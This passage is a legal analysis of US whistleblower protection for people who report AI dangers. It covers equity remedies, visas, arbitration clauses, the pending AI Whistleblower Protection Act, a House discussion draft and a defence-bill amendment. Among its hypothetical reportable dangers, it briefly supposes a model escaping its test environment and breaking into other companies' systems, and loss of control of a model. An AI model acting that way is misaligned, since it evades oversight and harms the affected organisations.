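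The statutes' wording adds to the disagreement. Sarbanes-Oxley provides all relief necessary to make the worker "whole", which gives her a good argument for recovering the equity she would have earned. Dodd-Frank requires twice the "back pay otherwise owed" but does not specify whether shares count as pay. In *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), a California appeals court held that stock options were not "wages" under the state's Labor Code. Employers can cite that ruling, although it does not decide what "back pay" means in a federal statute. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court held that an employee who resigned before his restricted shares vested had not earned them. A whistleblower can distinguish that case because she did not choose to leave.

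Reinstatement may help a worker who lost unvested shares. If she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, she can ask for the shares to vest as if she had never left. If she no longer wants to work there, she has to persuade the court to value them.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name equity explicitly in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. They argue that uncertainty about equity may most deter senior staff, who often know the most and have the most equity to lose.

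### Workers on visas

A whistleblower who is fired while on a work visa may have to leave the country, and back pay cannot make up for that. Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship, most commonly the H-1B. After losing her job, an H-1B worker generally has up to 60 days, or until her authorised stay ends if that is sooner, to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave.

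If the dismissed engineer has an H-1B visa, her 60-day grace period ends on 14 August. OSHA is unlikely to have decided her case by then, and she cannot yet move it to federal court. She can continue the case from abroad, but reinstatement will not help her much unless she regains permission to work in the United States. Losing her sponsor may also set back an application for permanent residence.

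An employer can also use the visa to retaliate. If the company had kept the engineer on but refused to renew her sponsorship because of her report, she could argue that the refusal was discrimination under Sarbanes-Oxley, which also forbids retaliation other than dismissal. Even if she won, the Labor Department could not grant her a visa.

Immigration law protects H-1B workers who report violations of the visa programme's own rules, such as underpayment, and provides for them to look for other work while they remain eligible to stay. These protections don't cover workers who report a dangerous AI model. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work for whistleblowers who can make a credible case of retaliation. This permission would be much more useful if it were tied to the complaint rather than the final judgment, because an immigration deadline usually comes before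 the judgment.

### Arbitration clauses

Many employment contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An arbitrator can award the same remedies, but there is no jury, the hearing is usually private and the losing side has little chance of appeal. A worker who signed such a clause can still report to an agency and file a complaint with OSHA or an inspector general, but the clause may affect whether she can later sue in court.

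Sarbanes-Oxley makes these clauses unenforceable for claims under section 806 if the worker agreed to them before the dispute arose. The money-laundering and sanctions statute does the same, as do the laws that protect people who report tax fraud or consumer finance violations.

Dodd-Frank's retaliation ban contains no such rule, and the Second Circuit held in *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019) that an employer could send a Dodd-Frank claim to arbitration. The engineer might therefore have to present the same facts twice, to a jury for single back pay and to an arbitrator for double back pay. Courts also generally enforce arbitration clauses against workers who bring retaliation claims under the False Claims Act.

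The contractor statutes are harder to interpret. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that they do not rule out compulsory arbitration, because a worker who goes to arbitration keeps her rights and remedies under the statute. A worker could reasonably have read the statutes' ban on waiving rights and their guarantee of a jury to mean the opposite. The decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and courts elsewhere may follow it.

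State whistleblower claims can also end up in arbitration. California and New York have tried to limit compulsory arbitration of employment disputes, but the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements. An engineer who relies on SB 53 or section 740 should ask her lawyer to read her employment contract before deciding where to file. Some contracts let new employees opt out of arbitration within a few weeks of signing, and a worker who opted out can take her claim to court.

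## What the pending federal bills would change

Congress is considering several bills that would protect workers who report AI dangers, but the main ones had not become law by 8 December 2026. The most important is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect workers at almost any company who report weak security or some dangers that break no law. However, some of its wording could leave out workers its sponsors probably wanted to help.

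### What the main bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or other means. The lapse does not have to be serious, so an engineer could report a shared password that gives access to a leading model's weights. But the technology must be about as capable as the best available at the time, so the engineer might have no protection if the password gave access only to a model that rivals overtook two years ago.

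Under the bill, an AI violation can be any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The contractor statutes and the Whistleblower Protection Act do not list national security, so this second category would cover some dangers that those laws do not.

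The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer can be anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for work, not just an AI developer. The bill could, for example, protect a bank clerk who reports that the bank's lending model breaks federal discrimination law. Its definition of an employer uses the word "person", which courts usually presume excludes the federal government, so a CAISI scientist would still need the Whistleblower Protection Act.

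The bill would protect a worker who reports to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports inside the company to a supervisor or anyone the worker reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. It would not protect reports to journalists or to outside safety organisations such as METR. CAISI might not count as a regulatory agency, so a worker who reports to it would be safer also reporting to the FBI or a member of Congress.

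A worker who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she seeks relief. The bill offers no financial award for reporting.

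### A danger the company has not yet had time to address

Gitau and colleagues, who work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that no other federal whistleblower law uses this test and that the bill does not define it. They fear that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. They also fear that a company could defend itself by pointing to even a cosmetic response.

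The bill's reasonable-belief clause partly solves this problem by protecting a worker who reports conduct she reasonably believes is an AI violation. She does not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. In the biological weapons case, an engineer who knows how easily a tester defeated the new safeguards could reasonably believe that the company has not responded appropriately, even if a court later disagrees. If managers were secretly preparing a better fix, that should not count against her.

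The clause gives much less protection to a worker who reports a danger as soon as she finds it. Suppose the engineer sees the results on Monday morning and emails her director at noon. On Tuesday he dismisses her so that she cannot tell anyone else. When she sent the email, the company had not had a chance to respond, and she did not believe that it had failed to. She could argue that it should have prevented the danger, but that stretches the word "respond". She would have the same difficulty if she had gone straight to the FBI.

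The wording adds a real burden, though a smaller one than Gitau and colleagues suggest, and deleting it would be the simplest solution. A defender of the wording could say that safety testers find dangers every day, and that Congress should not turn every routine test result into a whistleblower case. But a company could still dismiss a tester for other reasons, and the contractor statutes protect reports of danger regardless of how anyone responded. If Congress keeps the wording, a worker should explain in her report what the company has done about the danger and why that is not enough.

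### Staff at outside evaluators

Gitau and colleagues also warn that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a developer's models. The bill does not protect these researchers from retaliation by the developer, but it appears to protect them from retaliation by their own employers.

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit evaluator learns that a developer gave a federal agency a false summary of her tests. She tells the FBI, and the evaluator fires her to stay on good terms with the developer. She should have a claim against the evaluator under the bill, because the evaluator is her employer, since it pays her, and the bill does not require that her employer committed the violation.

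Her position is much weaker if the developer, which does not pay her, punishes her by cutting off her access or asking the evaluator to replace her. She could point out that the bill forbids employers to retaliate "directly or indirectly" against "a covered individual", without saying that the person must be their own employee. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Lawson v. FMR*, but this bill is worded differently, and a court might not apply the same reasoning to it.

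An outside evaluator has no clear protection for reporting her findings to the developer's head of safety, often her first step, because the bill protects internal reports only to people at her own employer. An academic who tests a model without pay might have no protection at all.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with an employer. They would also let these people sue directly in federal court when a Labor Department complaint is unsuitable. The wider coverage would protect evaluators well, but it could also include thousands of customers who try a product before release. Congress could avoid this by limiting coverage to people who receive access to test or audit the system.

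### A deadline of 90 days

Under the bill, workers would probably have only 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The complaint must follow the "rules and procedures" of 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), the aviation safety law, which include a 90-day deadline. The bill's six-year limit applies only to lawsuits in federal court, which workers can file only after complaining to the Labor Department.

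Sarbanes-Oxley also borrows the aviation procedure, but Congress gave it a separate deadline of 180 days. The bill sets no separate deadline. The anti-money-laundering statute borrows the procedure too, and OSHA gives workers 90 days to complain under that statute. A worker could argue that a 90-day limit makes little sense alongside a six-year one, but she would be unwise to rely on that argument.

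The engineer in the previous section, whose company dismissed her on 15 June, would have until 13 September to complain under this bill, compared with 12 December under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she missed the September deadline, the company would argue that she could not go to court either, because she had never filed a valid complaint.

The bill's text bars a lawsuit six years after the retaliation or three years after the worker discovers the facts, whichever comes first. Most dismissed workers would therefore have three years to sue, as under Dodd-Frank. Gitau and colleagues instead describe the deadline as the later of the two dates.

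The bill is also unclear about what a worker must prove in court. It applies the aviation law's contributing-factor test to complaints at the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat the test for lawsuits. An employer could argue that the words "because of" therefore require but-for causation in court. A judge might well reject this argument, since the lawsuit continues the same complaint. Congress could settle both questions by copying two provisions from Sarbanes-Oxley.

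### Other changes that Gitau and colleagues propose

The bill protects only reports of federal violations, but most laws written for frontier developers are state laws. Gitau and colleagues propose extending it to cover violations of state AI laws and reports to state regulators. This would matter most to someone like the engineer in Austin, who could rely on the federal law if her company broke California's SB 53, even if California's Labor Code did not protect her.

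The bills would also protect workers who help a colleague make a report or refuse an order that they reasonably believe is illegal. An engineer would be protected for refusing to falsify a test result meant for a federal agency, but not for refusing to release a dangerous model if the release was lawful.

To deter retaliation, one proposal would impose civil penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could pay up to $50 million per violation, far more than it would owe most dismissed workers. Managers who knowingly and wilfully retaliate could also face up to a year in prison, or up to five years in the most serious cases. The proposal's proponents expect the threat of prosecution to matter more than actual prosecutions, which have been rare under the existing criminal law on retaliation.

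Another amendment would copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and forbid confidentiality agreements that could discourage a report. Under the current text, such an agreement could not defeat a worker's claim, but a company could still ask her to sign one. The amendment would help people who never come forward because they believe their contract forbids it.

Gitau and colleagues also want judges to have a clear power to issue injunctions that protect a worker's job while her case continues. This would be useful because OSHA's preliminary reinstatement orders can be hard to enforce. They would add a 90-day presumption of retaliation and explicit protection for equity and visas.

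Their most controversial proposal would protect some reports to the public. A worker could go to a newspaper if official channels had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting officially would be futile. The protection would not cover classified information. Federal employees already have broad protection for public disclosures, so the proposal is less radical than it sounds. But no agency can stop the release of a dangerous general-purpose model, so a worker could often argue that an official report would be futile. Congress could limit the protection to imminent dangers and cases where an agency has ignored a report.

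### The six test cases under the main bill

The table shows how much the bill would improve protection for a typical private-sector worker.

| Concern | Improvement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly guarded weights | Large | The bill covers security lapses that break no law |
| Diverted chips | Probably large | Smuggling AI chips is a federal crime related to AI |
| Model enters another company's systems | Uncertain | The worker may have to show a danger to public safety or national security |
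| Skipped safety test | Small | No federal law requires the test, and the bill does not cover state violations |
| Defective model sold to an agency | Small for most workers | The contractor statutes and the False Claims Act already protect the report |
| Ignored biological weapons finding | Large | Managers knew about a serious danger and released the model anyway |

The bill would probably cover Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security, because the directors had authority to deal with the problem. It would not cover the document he shared with outside researchers.

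The warehouse worker who finds relabelled AI chips would have a much clearer claim than she has today. Her employer might object that selling hardware is not developing or using AI, but the words "related to" should be broad enough to cover the sale, especially if the chips are going to a data centre that trains models.

The bill's reference to national security would help a worker who warns that a model may escape its test environment. A model that can break into companies without human help could threaten national security, even if the data it stole endangered no one's health. If managers heard her warning and refused to delay the test, she could also cite their failure to respond. It would be harder to argue that the bill covers an isolated escape that caused little harm.

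She would still need something beyond the skipped test, such as a false statement to investors or a federal agency. She could also argue that the company skipped the test to avoid confirming a danger it already suspected, but she would probably need evidence of that danger.

The bill would have an unexpected benefit for employees of intelligence contractors, because it has no exception for their work. An engineer who reports that her company lied to an intelligence agency about a defective model could take her retaliation claim to a jury, instead of leaving the final decision to the head of the agency. The government could still argue that a trial would expose state secrets.

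### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte is the main sponsor of the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). Section 113 of the draft borrows much of the whistleblower bill's wording but covers fewer subjects.

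| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Section 113 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same |
| Weak security that breaks no law | Yes | No separate protection |
| Violations of federal law related to AI | Yes | Yes |
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Unclear |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | The same |
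| State AI laws | No override | Another section of the draft overrides some for three years |

The draft is unclear about dangers because, instead of describing them, it protects any "lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If a court applied that paragraph to private companies, the engineer with the biological weapons finding could use section 113 without showing that anyone had failed to respond.

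Her company would reply that the paragraph is about federal employees and the government's actions. She could answer that federal employees already have this protection, so the reference would have almost no effect unless it helped private workers. Her argument is reasonable, but the sponsors' summary makes it harder to defend. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes section 113 as protecting workers who report "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention dangers. The sponsors could remove the doubt by writing the danger test into the section.

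Even on the narrower reading, section 113 would protect some reports that the main bill would not, because the draft would create new federal duties. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Skipping a promised test or ignoring the framework's security measures for model weights could then violate federal law.

Frontier developers would also have to tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the draft, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If a developer failed to notify CAISI of an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an employee could therefore report that failure as a federal violation.

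CAISI would also gain the power to license outside auditors and write rules for them, so it would look much more like a regulatory agency. The auditors are not on section 113's list of recipients. An employee who honestly answers an auditor's questions could argue that she is assisting a federal investigation, but the auditor works for a private organisation that the developer has hired. She would be safer sending the same information to CAISI.

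These duties on developers would expire three years after the draft became law, unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 has no expiry date, so workers would still be protected, but much of the conduct they could have reported would no longer be a violation.

### What would happen to state protections

For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would not affect generally applicable state laws, common-law claims, or rules about what happens after a developer releases a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

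California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should remain in force because they apply to employers in every industry. An engineer in New York could still report a substantial and specific danger under section 740. An engineer in California could use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the new federal duties, even if SB 53's rules on safety frameworks no longer applied.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are at greater risk, and the draft leaves unclear whether they would remain in force. A developer would argue that they belong to a law written specifically for companies that develop frontier models. An employee could reply that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development, and that it still applies to dangers from models already in use.

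The risk assessor in San Francisco could therefore lose her clearest protection for reporting a danger and have to rely on the disputed reference in section 113. The engineer in Austin would gain from the draft because she has little state protection to lose. Congress could protect both by stating the danger test clearly in section 113 and exempting state whistleblower laws from the override.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no provision that overrides state law. In a December 2025 letter listed by Gitau and colleagues, a coalition of whistleblower groups supported the bill and opposed federal preemption.

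### The amendment to the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill nearly every year, and members often attach proposals that would struggle to pass alone. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted amendment 6115 to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill on 24 June (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which left it available for senators to take up later.

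Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. They say the amendment strengthens that act by covering contractors as well as employees, but the act already covers independent contractors. If the amendment uses the same wording, it would have the same problems with deadlines and the company's response.

On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to begin considering its defence bill, according to BillTrack50. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated bill on 8 December, based on the version it had approved on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment eight days after the committee reported its bill, so that bill did not include it, but negotiators could still have added it to the negotiated one.

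Whether the negotiated bill includes the amendment is unconfirmed. The committee's announcement does not mention it, and the division titles in the U.S. House of Representatives text do not settle the question because one of them is "Other Matters". A worker should have a lawyer check the final text before relying on the amendment. Searching for "AI security vulnerability" could help locate it, though the negotiators may have changed the wording.

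The original bill has made little visible progress. In mid-2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed six cosponsors and showed the bill still with the Senate's health and labour committee. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* recorded no committee work. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

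### Other proposals

A narrower bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025, would help some AI workers on government contracts. The bill, which the Senate took up in 2026, is meant to protect whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the reprisal. For example, it could help an engineer whose company removes her from a military AI project at a Pentagon official's demand.

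In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day. It is unclear whether either proposal would protect whistleblowers directly. But if Congress imposed new safety duties on developers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports that a company had broken them.

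### Arguments for and against a separate AI law

The best objection to the main bill is that parts of it are vague. Almost any software has a flaw that "could potentially" help a thief, so an employee who complains about a minor one might gain a retaliation claim. Managers might then hesitate to dismiss her for poor work. Supporters can answer that her belief would have to be reasonable and that the company could still dismiss her for other reasons. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" test for decades.

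That history helps clarify what counts as a danger, but not what counts as a security vulnerability under the new definition. Congress could limit the definition to lapses that create a material risk of theft. This would still protect an engineer who reports that hundreds of people can download a model's weights, but would exclude a complaint about a broken lock on an empty office.

Companies may also worry about leaks. A worker could send a sensitive test result to any member of Congress, whose office may keep it less secure than the company does. Supporters can reply that Sarbanes-Oxley and the contractor statutes already protect reports to Congress, and that the bill covers only "lawful" acts and does not cover disclosures to the press.

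Existing trade-secret immunity covers reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill defines a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation" but does not make that failure illegal, so a company could argue that the immunity does not apply to a confidential report about a danger that breaks no law. Congress should extend the immunity to every report the bill protects. Otherwise, companies may still be able to sue some workers over the information they disclosed, even if the bill protects their jobs.

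Employers would have some costs even if nobody sued them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says companies may need to update their reporting channels, confidentiality agreements and training, though the bill does not require any company to create a reporting channel or train its staff. The bill has no exemption for small businesses, and it could cover a shop that uses AI to schedule shifts. For a company that does not retaliate, the main costs would be legal advice and better records of why it dismisses people.

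The argument that existing laws are enough is fair when the concern is a model sold to the government or a false statement to a listed company's investors. It is much less convincing for poorly guarded weights or the biological weapons finding, because an employee's protection can then depend on whether her company has a federal contract or which state she works in, and neither has much to do with how dangerous the model is.

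A related objection is that Congress should first decide which AI risks to prohibit, because reports of violations would then be easier to judge. Supporters answer that officials need information from insiders before they can write sensible rules. Fisher Phillips describes a June 2025 letter in which public interest groups similarly told Senate leaders that whistleblowers are often the first to notice dangerous conduct that may not yet be illegal.

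Sayidali and colleagues also point out that Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron collapsed and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. They want Congress to protect AI workers before a comparable disaster. This is a good reason to act early, but protecting people who report a danger does not give anyone the power to respond to it. If an engineer tells the FBI about a dangerous but lawful model, the bill could protect her job, but the company could keep selling the model.
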